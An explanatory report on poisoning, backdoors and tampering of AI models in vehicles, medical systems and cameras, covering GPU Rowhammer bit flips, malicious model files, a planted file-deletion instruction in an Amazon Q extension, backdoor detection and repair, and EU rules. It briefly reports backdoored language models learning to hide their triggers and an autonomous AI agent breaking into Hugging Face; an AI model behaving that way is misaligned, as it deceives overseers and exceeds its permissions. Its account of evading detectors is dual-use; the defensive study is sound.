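Large models usually run on separate graphics cards with their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, caused the first known Rowhammer flips on such a card, an Nvidia A6000. They found eight flips in the parts of memory they tested. Two of these could change the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight, and one such flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80.3% to 0.02%. The attack took up to 50 attempts, or about half an hour, per model.

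That result is sabotage rather than a backdoor, and a user would notice it immediately. The attacker must also share the card with the victim, as some cloud customers do when they take turns on one. The researchers found no flips on two other Nvidia cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

They had also switched off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits so that the card can repair a flipped bit. With ECC on, a one-bit backdoor should fail, because the card corrects the bit when it reads the weight. Nvidia recommended switching ECC on, although this uses about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

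*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then showed that error-correcting code (ECC) isn't enough. Hammering the critical rows more intensely produced 500 to 23,500 times as many flips as earlier attacks on graphics cards. The ECC on these cards can correct one flip in a block that appears to be 16 bytes. It can detect two flips but not correct them, and it may miss three. With ECC off, the team found roughly 190,000 flips on four cards, including 387 double flips and two triple flips. An attacker who wanted to change a particular weight without triggering the error check would therefore have very few places to do it.

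But the attacker may not need to change the weight this way. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each error disabled the card until someone reset it. The card kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error. By using the corrupted data in that interval, they could take full control of the computer, which would let an attacker replace the model.

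The GPUThor team tested the takeover with ECC switched on only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards didn't let them enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* nevertheless reports that the takeover works with ECC on all four. Nvidia published a security notice in August 2026.

### Poisoning compared with tampering

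The table compares poisoning with the two kinds of tampering.

| | Poisoned data | Edited file | Flipped bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to get examples into the training data | A copy of the model and a way to get the edited version installed | A copy of the model and a program on the machine that runs it |
| Precision | Uncertain until somebody trains the model | High, and the attacker can test it first | High for some models, but limited by the machine's weak cells |
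| Reach | Every model trained on the data | Every device that installs the file | One machine, until it reloads the model |
| Traces | Altered examples in the dataset | A file that differs from the original | No change in the file, but possibly errors in the memory log |

Editing the finished model file gives the attacker the most control. A poisoner has to guess how the developer will train the model and hope the effect survives later training, but someone who edits the final version can keep adjusting it until it works. The edited file remains as evidence, though, and an investigator who has a trusted original can compare the two. A hospital that trained on poisoned data may have no clean version of its model to use for comparison.

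Flipped bits are the hardest of the three to investigate afterwards, because restarting the software normally erases them by loading a clean copy of the model from the file. An attacker can make the flips permanent by causing them during the last stage of training, because the developer then saves the altered weights. If ECC is on, repeated hammering will probably leave a record, because the card counts the single-bit flips it corrects.

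### A car, a hospital server and a networked camera

An attacker would most plausibly alter a car's model through the supplier that provides it or the update system that installs it. One altered file could reach an entire fleet. Checking the file's digital signature in each car would prevent this only if the file was altered after the manufacturer signed it. A Rowhammer attack seems much less practical. The attacker would have to run a program on each car's driving computer, map the weak cells in its memory, and then place the trigger on the road. Someone who can already run programs on that computer may be able to interfere with the steering or braking commands directly.

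A hospital that downloads and fine-tunes open models is more exposed to file editing. Staff can check the hash of a well-known model, but they would have to trust the makers of a specialised version. An administrator could also replace the file after testing, but regular comparison with the approved copy would reveal the change. Bit flips matter mainly if the hospital rents time on a shared graphics card. If the hospital runs the model on its own server, a stranger would first have to break in, and could then edit the file or read patients' records without flipping bits.

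A networked camera may be the easiest of the three to reach, since owners often leave cameras running for years with little supervision. An intruder who controls one could switch it off or replay old footage, but a guard might notice either. Replacing the model so that it ignores one person is less conspicuous, because the picture on the guard's screen stays normal. For small cameras, however, face recognition often runs on a central server, where editing a single file would hide the person from every camera on the network.

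## Has this happened to systems in use?

ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, contains no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a vehicle, medical or surveillance system in use. MITRE, the US non-profit that runs it, had published 68 case studies by the end of July 2026. It labels each one an incident or an exercise, in which researchers attack a system to show that they can. The last 61 entries are 46 exercises and 15 incidents. Only one of those incidents involved somebody corrupting what a model learned, and that model was a chatbot.

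The catalogue can't settle the question, because it includes only attacks that a victim or a researcher has made public. Recall notices for cars and safety reports for medical devices mostly describe malfunctions, and a poisoned model's mistake would probably be listed as one too unless somebody had investigated the training data. For *Data poisoning*, the security company Vectra AI searched several large 2026 surveys for a figure on how often poisoning happens and found none.

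Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, nevertheless argues that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". The memorandum, written for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, relies mainly on two real events, the Tay chatbot and the Pravda network, and two research studies. In one study, Carlini and colleagues edited no Wikipedia articles and replaced images only in a private copy of LAION-400M. The other, the memorandum's only medical case, is a 2018 study of models for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner.

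### A chatbot, a spam filter and antivirus software

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users of the message board 4chan organised a campaign of abusive tweets, and Tay began sending similar ones to other people. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. The episode shows that people with no inside access can corrupt a system that learns directly from the public, but the problem was obvious to anyone who read Tay's tweets, so it isn't evidence that such an attack could go unnoticed. Developers of lane detectors and diagnostic models also don't normally train them on unvetted input from the public.

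Gmail faced at least four large-scale attempts to skew its spam filter between November 2017 and early 2018, according to a CSO Online article that Vectra AI cites. A spammer can try this by opening many accounts and marking spam as legitimate. These attempts are better evidence of a lasting motive than Tay is, because spammers lose money whenever the filter works. It is unclear how much extra spam got through.

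The third case involved VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for antivirus companies to examine. Somebody ran a common type of ransomware through a program that rewrites code and uploaded the variants. Several companies then began classifying the variants as that ransomware, although most of the files wouldn't run. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at McAfee discovered this and found that all the files had the same compile time (the recorded time when a program was built).

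Of the three, this is the most like an attack on a hospital's archive, because the uploader added plausible files to a dataset that professionals relied on. But the reported result was false alarms about files that mostly didn't work, and there was no trigger or hidden behaviour. The uploader's purpose is unclear.

ATLAS also rates the evidence for each type of attack. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "feasible" as shown in research, "demonstrated" as shown on a realistic system, and "realized" as used by an attacker in a real incident. Training-data poisoning is now rated "realized", the top rating. A single incident against any kind of AI system is enough for that rating, so it doesn't show that attackers have poisoned systems in cars or hospitals.

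### Malware in a model file

A model file can harm its user without changing the model's answers. Some common file formats can hold program code as well as weights, and the code runs when somebody loads the file. Malicious code in the file can attack the computer, for instance by stealing passwords or locking files, whereas a backdoor in the weights only changes the model's decisions. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a demonstration of a malicious code attack, in which researchers at the security company HiddenLayer hid ransomware in an image recognition model.

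Criminals already use this method. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner could check only files that loaded completely, so the attackers broke the files so that the malicious code ran before loading failed. Vectra AI reports that JFrog, another security company, counted 495 malicious models on the site in its data for 2025.

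A better-known case followed in May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports on a copy of a genuine OpenAI release. Its description was almost the same as the original's, but with an added instruction to run a script. The script printed fake training messages while it downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a number HiddenLayer considers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated.

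HiddenLayer doesn't report any change to a model's decisions. But the case shows that people will run files from an unknown publisher if the page looks popular, and someone distributing a backdoored model could exploit that. The stolen data included keys for cloud services and remote computers, which a thief could use to reach a company's training data.

Tampering with the weights of published models has so far been confined to research. In 2023 Mithril Security uploaded a language model to Hugging Face that it had edited to state a falsehood. MITRE lists this as an exercise, along with a later attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu. They left the weights alone and edited the chat template, the text in a model file that software wraps around each question before the model receives it. When a trigger appeared, the template added the attacker's instructions. The attack worked on 18 models.

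In July 2025 an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to an extension for Amazon Q, a programming assistant. The code contained instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered extension four days later and acknowledged the problem six days after that. According to Amazon, a syntax error had stopped the code from running. The attacker didn't alter the model, but this is the closest known parallel to tampering through a car's update system, because customers received the altered product from Amazon itself.

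In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face. The company's first report, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

### Web pages written for chatbots and crawlers

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. A study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* describes it as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. Hershkovitz adds that the network has placed material in some language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may later collect it.

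Chatbots usually find the pages they cite by searching the web for the user's question, so the citations are good evidence that the network has influenced what chatbots consult, but weak evidence that it has changed any model's weights. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a reporter who spent 20 minutes writing a web page of invented claims about technology journalists' skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claims less than 24 hours later. Developers don't retrain large models overnight, so the chatbots probably found the page through live search, despite the post's title. A medical assistant that searches the open web is exposed in the same way, but a lane detector isn't, because it doesn't look anything up.

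Some people also want to corrupt training data as a protest. In January 2026, Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reported the launch of Poison Fountain, a project that aims to do this by getting AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted material. Its members work for major US AI companies, according to a source who spoke to The Register and whose account Futurism repeated. The project is clear evidence of intent, but whether it has damaged any model is unknown. Doing so would be hard, because clean data dilutes general corruption and developers filter what they collect.

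TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that hospitals, banks and government agencies are more attractive targets because their models often use narrower datasets with fewer security checks. That may be true for an insider, but a protester's poisoned web pages would not normally reach a hospital's private archive.

People who cloak their photographs with Fawkes probably come closest to poisoning surveillance in practice. Fawkes is popular enough that face-search companies may well have collected some cloaked photographs, but its popularity doesn't show that any company's system failed because of them.

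### Cheaper ways to attack

The simplest explanation for the missing cases is that attackers have easier options. The best evidence comes from face recognition, where criminals have stolen large sums by fooling systems without poisoning anything. In one case, attackers bought cheap, customised mobile phones and used them to get past a foreign tax authority's face recognition system. The authority lost more than $77 million, according to MITRE. In another, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California under stolen identities. He put photographs of himself in wigs on fake driving licences, then wore the same wigs in the selfies that the identity service ID.me compared with them. He received at least $3.4 million.

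Both were evasion attacks, and neither required any knowledge of how the model worked. Criminals who don't want to buy wigs can buy ProKYC, a tool that produces fake identity documents and matching selfie videos. Makers of phishing websites have similarly altered company logos by hand to fool an image classifier. (That worked on the classifier, but other parts of the security system caught the sites.)

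Criminals can make money from a hospital faster with ransomware than with poisoned scans. Someone who breaks into a hospital's network can encrypt its records and demand a ransom the same week. To profit from poisoned scans, they would have to wait for the next round of training, hope the backdoor survived it, and find someone willing to pay for a tumour to be missed. Vectra AI points out that poisoning an organisation's internal data requires write access, gained through stolen credentials, a badly configured account or an insider. An intruder with that access can often steal or encrypt the data instead.

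Attackers have had many opportunities to tamper with models. In 2023 researchers at Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private software registries exposed on the internet, about 70% of which let strangers write to them. The registries contained over 1,000 different AI models. MITRE records this as an exercise and mentions no case in which an attacker replaced one of the models. If many criminals wanted to tamper with models, at least a few cases would probably be known.

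This argument is much weaker for attackers who don't want quick money. Ransomware victims know they have been attacked, so ransomware is useless to an employee who wants a model to favour one company's drug for years, or to somebody who wants cameras to keep missing one face. Hershkovitz describes a state that plants a dormant backdoor and activates it during a crisis. All of these attackers have reason to put extra effort into an attack that nobody notices.

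### Would anyone notice?

A working backdoor would look like ordinary error, so the absence of known cases may only mean that they are hard to recognise. The attacks that came to light were conspicuous or left technical traces. Tay insulted people in public, the VirusTotal files shared a compile time, and the malware on Hugging Face contacted outside servers. The car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had misclassified her with no attacker involved, and a poisoned model might have left a similar record. Abtahi's estimates of how long it takes to discover an attack on a medical system range from a few months to several years, so attacks from 2025 could still be undiscovered.

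The strength of this reply depends on how often a real attack would become public. Suppose that each attack has an independent chance d of somebody discovering and reporting it. If there have been N attacks, the chance of no public case is

(1 − d)^N

The table gives the largest N for which this chance is still at least 5%.

| Chance that an attack becomes public | Attacks that could have happened without a public case |
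|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

If half of all attacks become public, the lack of any publicly known cases means there have been very few, but if only one in a hundred does, there could have been almost 300. Nobody has measured the share of backdoor attacks that become public, and it is probably low for backdoors that cause only a handful of failures.

A low d makes the empty record weak evidence against attacks, but it isn't evidence that any took place. Attackers can also be discovered in ways unrelated to the model. They advertise their tools, as ProKYC's sellers did, or the police arrest them and seize their computers. A sizeable criminal trade in backdoors would probably have produced an advertisement or a court case by now, so poisoning by criminals in these three fields is probably rare. This reasoning applies much less to intelligence services and lone insiders, who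 have nothing to advertise.

### Telling rare from unnoticed

More incident reports won't help distinguish between the two explanations, because they cover only attacks that somebody noticed. To do that, investigators would have to choose systems at random and check them for poisoning whether or not anything had gone wrong. Carlini and colleagues did a small version of this when they searched two web datasets for signs of replaced images and found none. Investigators would need to search hospital archives and carmakers' driving data in a similar way.

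Suppose auditors examine 300 randomly chosen models and find no backdoors. If their method never misses one, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such models have a backdoor. If it finds only 60% of backdoors, they need about 500 models to reach the same conclusion. They can estimate the method's detection rate by secretly adding deliberately backdoored models to the sample and counting how many they catch. Without this test, they could be finding no backdoors just because the method doesn't work.

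Records of failures would help too, if companies kept the camera images or scans involved. Unlike ordinary errors, which should have many causes, errors from one backdoor should share a feature, such as the same object at the roadside. Investigators could then retrain the model without one supplier's data. If those errors disappeared, that would identify the source of the problem, but investigators would still need messages, payments or a confession to show that somebody had caused it on purpose.

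Hospitals that compare notes could see a pattern in strange misses that each may dismiss on its own. But companies have reasons to keep such cases private, including lawsuits and lost sales. MITRE wants to use ATLAS for secure reporting of AI incidents, which could make sharing them easier. If companies routinely investigated unexplained failures and shared the results, several years without a case would be much stronger evidence that attacks are rare.

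## Can poisoning be detected and undone?

An audit of randomly chosen models can catch only the backdoors that its detection method can find. Current methods find many backdoors that have a small, fixed trigger, but they miss subtler ones, and no efficient test can catch every possible backdoor. Developers can reliably undo poisoning by retraining from scratch if they have clean data. Repairs short of full retraining often weaken a backdoor, but it is hard to show that they have removed it.

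### Inspecting the data

Take Abtahi's example of 250 poisoned images in a training set of a million. If a reviewer checks n images at random and recognises a poisoned one with probability q, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − 0.00025 × q)^n

| Chance of recognising a poisoned image | Chance of finding one in 1,000 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | about 12,000 |
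| 50% | 12% | about 24,000 |
| 10% | 2.5% | about 120,000 |

At ten seconds an image, one person could make 12,000 checks in about 33 hours. That is practical, but it is enough only if the reviewer recognises every poisoned image on sight, which clean-label attacks make unlikely. For example, Han and colleagues made road photographs that looked normal until software shrank them.

A developer who finds one poisoned image still has to find the rest. A sample of 12,000 images would contain three on average, leaving 247 in the training set. The developer could look for something the three have in common, such as the annotator who labelled them, and then check everything from that source. If all 250 came from one of 50 equally large hospitals, checking about 240 of that hospital's images would give a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. But a developer who suspects no hospital in particular would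 have to check 240 images from each, or 12,000 in total, which is as many as in the original sample.

Software can check every image, but it needs a definition of "suspicious". *Backdoor4Good* (2026) mentions Spectral Signatures, a 2018 method that looks for statistical anomalies. The developer trains a model on all the data, then records the numbers that one of its inner layers produces for each image with a given label. In BadNets, the images labelled "speed limit" were mostly of speed-limit signs, but some were of stop signs with a yellow square. The software finds the direction in which the layer's numbers vary most and discards the images furthest along it.

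This works best when the poisoned images form a distinct group large enough to affect that direction. A few hundred among several hundred thousand may be too few. The filter can also discard rare but genuine images, such as a photo of a sign half covered in snow. According to *Run-Off Election* (2023), researchers have often broken such defences quickly by adapting their attacks.

### Taking a vote among many models

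Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a defence that doesn't require finding the poison. The developer splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote on every input. Each example's content determines which part it goes into. For images, their software adds up the pixel values, divides by k and uses the remainder. Adding or deleting one example therefore changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

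If the winning class has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result can't change as long as the attacker has added or deleted no more than

(a − b) / 2

examples, rounded down. (The rule for breaking ties can reduce this by one.) Suppose that 70 of 100 models read a sign as "stop" and 25 read it as "speed limit". Each model the attacker corrupts can take a vote from one class and give it to the other, which narrows the gap by two. After 22 such changes, "stop" still leads by 48 to 47. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting one example and adding another.

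The robust averages used in federated learning follow a similar idea, but this method comes with a guarantee for each answer. The guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger and holds even if the attacker knows about the defence. It means only that this amount of poison couldn't have changed the answer, which may still be wrong.

Levine and Feizi found that, for at least half of the test images, the vote could withstand over 500 added images for handwritten digits, 20 for German traffic signs, and only nine for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images while using only the labels from its own part. This raised the limits to over 600, 176 and over 300 changed labels respectively.

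The defence lowers accuracy because each model learns from so little data. On the digits, the version for false labels scored just over 93%, while ordinary networks exceed 99%. Even a unanimous vote needs about 500 models to withstand 250 added scans. If a million scans were divided among those models, each would learn from only 2,000. If one scan in 5,000 shows a certain rare disease, about two thirds of the models would have no case of it in their training data.

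Later versions give stronger guarantees with the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each part of the data to train several models, so their training sets overlap, and *Run-Off Election* adds a second vote between the two leading classes. The method still suits small datasets with a few possible poisoned examples better than hospital archives or web text.

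### Searching a finished model

A hospital that buys a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it has to examine the model itself. A method called Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class y′, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class. In the notation used earlier, it minimises

Σ L(f((1 − m) × x + m × p; w), y′) + λ × |m|

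where p is the patch's pattern, m marks the pixels it covers, |m| is its size, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. Suppose a patch of 10 pixels turns any sign into a speed limit, while every other class needs at least 80. The network probably has a backdoor for "speed limit", and the patch should resemble its trigger.

The search assumes a small trigger and a limited number of classes. It may miss Feng and colleagues' trigger for skin images, which spreads thinly over the whole picture, and a lane detector has no classes for it to compare.

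STRIP checks inputs instead, while the model is in use. It blends the incoming image with several clean ones and records how the model classifies each mixture. Mixtures based on an ordinary stop sign should produce varied predictions. If the sign carries a yellow square that overrides the rest of the image, the model keeps predicting "speed limit", and this lack of variation reveals the trigger. The method fails if blending destroys the trigger. It also takes time, since a car that made ten mixtures of each frame at 20 frames a second would have to run the model 200 more times every second.

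In pruning, the developer runs clean images through the model and deletes the neurons that hardly respond. In BadNets, some neurons fired only when the trigger was in view, so deleting them should weaken the backdoor with little damage to ordinary performance. A method called Fine-Pruning then trains the remaining network on clean data. An attacker can resist pruning by making the backdoor use neurons that the model also relies on for clean images.

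Han and colleagues report that their cone backdoor withstood defences of all three types. They chose the attack and ran the tests themselves, but the result is plausible because Neural Cleanse and STRIP were designed for classifiers.

Backdoors in language models often share components with ordinary functions, even if the attacker doesn't plan it. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch languages. They examined the model's attention heads, which pass information between words. By their overlap figures, three to six of the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger were also among the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Deleting those heads would therefore damage normal behaviour too. *LLM Forensics* (2026) adds that the parts of a model that best detect a trigger often don't control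 the response. Switching off those parts rarely stopped the change of language, although switching off certain others did.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried pruning a collection of backdoored language models. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate from about 21% to 10% for backdoors that switch off refusals, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that make answers negative, the success rate fell from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of knowledge. Removing 90% of a model raised that rate to between 61% and 81% and reduced the model's knowledge score to the level of guessing. Some of this rise may have come from the judging model misclassifying the ruined model's text as negative.

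### What TrojAI found

The US government ran a long test of such methods in TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's design and results. Starting in 2020, NIST and other test teams prepared a series of challenges, each with a mixture of clean and backdoored models. Research teams submitted software to identify the backdoored ones. The results appeared on a public leaderboard, and outside teams could also compete.

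The challenges began with image classifiers in June 2020 and later covered text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors and, in April 2024, large language models. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme from finding backdoors to removing them as well, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Two challenges in 2024 tested repair methods on image classifiers and language models.

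Two approaches to detection did best. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works well on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but in large models the backdoor's effect on the weights is too slight to stand out. The other, trigger reconstruction, needs far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

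The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this much like a deliberate trigger. Such weaknesses are worth fixing when a detector reports them, even though they aren't sabotage. Detection methods also transferred poorly between fields. A detector for image models needed substantial changes before it worked on text, so a good result on traffic signs is weak evidence that a method will work on a medical chatbot.

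Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, because a defender can reduce the threat but can't be certain that a model is clean. They are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

### Scanning language models for backdoors

The difficulty is that there are too many possible triggers for a defender to try them all. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token phrases.

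Less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) described a way to shorten the search. Its scanner, developed at Microsoft, relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. The model often writes out fragments of its training data, including the trigger.
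2. Software looks for fragments that recur in these outputs, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA.
3. The scanner puts each fragment before a few ordinary questions. It gives a high rank to fragments that the model processes almost separately from the question, that make its output more predictable, and that change its usual answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

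The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can set off a backdoor.

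The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed hostile reply and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It detected 83% of the Llama-3.1-8B models backdoored to give the fixed reply, compared with 77% for an earlier method, BAIT, and 42% for another, ICLScan.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. With none in 13 tests, the true rate could be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. Even a much lower rate would matter on a public repository. If 10 of 10,000 models had backdoors and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, it would report about 100 clean models and nine backdoored ones. Someone would have to investigate them all, though a working trigger would make each case easier to check.

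The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer who can only send questions to a company's model can't use it. Microsoft (2026) also warns in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it as one of several defences. The scanner's last step must also recognise the harmful behaviour. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that finds security flaws. A scanner for medical models would need some way to recognise dangerous advice.

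The method may also fail when the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test used one setting instead of 510 and didn't reproduce the whole scanner, but it suggests that memorised examples don't always appear in a model's output. Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning. They succeeded with deliberately simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

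Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen, with about 800 backdoored models, to test a defender who knows which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. They tried the real trigger and about 24,000 random tokens, and ranked each by how often it produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Because they had put it on the list themselves, this shows that a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it, but not that a defender would think to try it. In one model, 97% of the random tokens also produced the unwanted behaviour, so the trigger's high rank meant nothing. Three automated searches that weren't given the trigger never found it.

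Defenders may not need to know the trigger if they can catch the model as it begins to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal numbers to separate normal from backdoored behaviour almost perfectly. Some were trained without the trigger. But researchers had backdoored the models on purpose, and a subtler backdoor might leave a weaker signal.

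### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any test that a computer could finish in a practical time. One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key.

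A dishonest developer builds a signature check into the network. The network treats tiny details of each image, such as the last bits of its pixel values, as a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the network outputs the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it behaves like a network without the check. The attacker can sign any image by changing it imperceptibly.

An auditor who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor. If each input had a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of carrying a valid signature, an auditor who had tried a billion inputs a second since the beginning of the universe would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding the backdoor. However, someone who examined the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

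Goldwasser and colleagues therefore also constructed a backdoor that stays hidden from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. This result covers only certain simple learning algorithms, which draw a large set of random numbers and then fit a model on top of them. The dishonest developer draws the numbers in a way that hides a backdoor, and no efficient test can tell them from numbers drawn honestly. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to networks whose workings the developer has deliberately scrambled, and to language models.

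Both of Goldwasser and colleagues' results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, which are unproven, though banks and websites also depend on them. The results also require an attacker who controls how the model is built. A stranger who posts web pages or an annotator who mislabels scans doesn't have that control.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such an attacker can't achieve the same secrecy. If a model can learn which inputs carry the trigger through ordinary training on labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. Kaneko tested four language models with one secret rule that was easy to learn and one that was hard. The attacker's and the defender's success rose together with the easy rule, and neither did better than chance with the hard one.

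The argument works only if the defender already has examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, which are usually the hardest thing to get. It also applies only to attacks made through the labels, so it excludes images optimised to hide the poison. Kaneko's result therefore doesn't give a hospital a way to test its models for backdoors, but it removes one reason to think such a test is impossible.

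Goldwasser and colleagues' proof does not rule out other defences. Developers can still find ordinary backdoors, and a customer can train the model without using the supplier's weights or random numbers. Reese and colleagues also cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that developers may be able to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it first.

### Repairing a poisoned model

Developers can repair a poisoned model. Tampering is the easiest to fix, because the owner can replace the altered model with a trusted copy. A company that kept a version from before the poisoned data arrived can also go back to it, but loses any later improvements.

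Further training on clean data is the simplest repair for a model that has learned a backdoor, but its results vary widely. It nearly removed one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors but only slightly weakened the mud attack on lane detectors. Reese and colleagues describe the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, in which several forms of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. One form, adversarial training, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

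A developer who has found the trigger can do better by training the model to ignore it. For BadNets, this would mean training on images of stop signs with yellow squares, correctly labelled as stop signs. An approximate version of the trigger may be enough, but the developer should test variations afterwards, since some may still activate the backdoor.

Researchers are also trying to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a method called targeted latent adversarial training improved removal in the models tested. The method disturbs the model's internal numbers during training, rather than its prompts, and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes using internal mechanisms that different backdoors share, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*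 (2026) explores ways to remove backdoors whose triggers are unknown.

Any of these repairs can leave a backdoor partly working. If a repair cuts a backdoor's success rate from 99% to 2%, an attacker who can try a face-recognition lock 50 times still has about a 64% chance of getting in (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. A developer who never found the trigger can't measure the remaining success rate.

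Full retraining avoids this problem if the data, the starting weights and the training software are all clean. A developer who can't identify the poisoned examples may have to leave out everything from a suspect supplier. Retraining is cheap for a lane detector trained on a few thousand photographs, but for a language model trained on trillions of tokens it may cost more than the owner can pay. A hospital that has fine-tuned somebody else's poisoned model can spend less by starting from a different model and repeating only the fine-tuning on its own records, once it has checked them.

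## What do governments require or recommend?

Many countries already require carmakers and medical device makers to manage cybersecurity risks. From December 2027, the EU will explicitly require makers of some AI systems to guard against data poisoning. None of the laws described here specifically requires a test for backdoors. No existing test could rule out a backdoor, so regulators mostly ask how a company collected its data, built its model and protects both. The most detailed official guidance on poisoning is voluntary.

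### Data and cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk, and two of its articles bear directly on poisoning. Article 10 requires makers to have procedures for the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data, and to look for gaps and biases. The data must also be as free of errors as possible. The article doesn't mention attackers, but a label that an attacker has falsified is still an error. A record of who supplied and labelled each image would help an investigator trace poisoned data, although Article 10 doesn't require one that detailed.

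Article 15 covers cybersecurity. As the law firm Lewis Silkin explains, its fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. It also lists data and model poisoning among the weaknesses that the maker's technical measures should address "where appropriate".

The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers insiders. The general duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", which doesn't obviously describe an annotator whose job is to write labels. The list of AI-specific attacks isn't limited to third parties, so a regulator could reasonably apply it to insiders too. The Act also gives "model poisoning" another meaning, the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. The general duty, rather than that term, covers protection against someone who edits a finished model.

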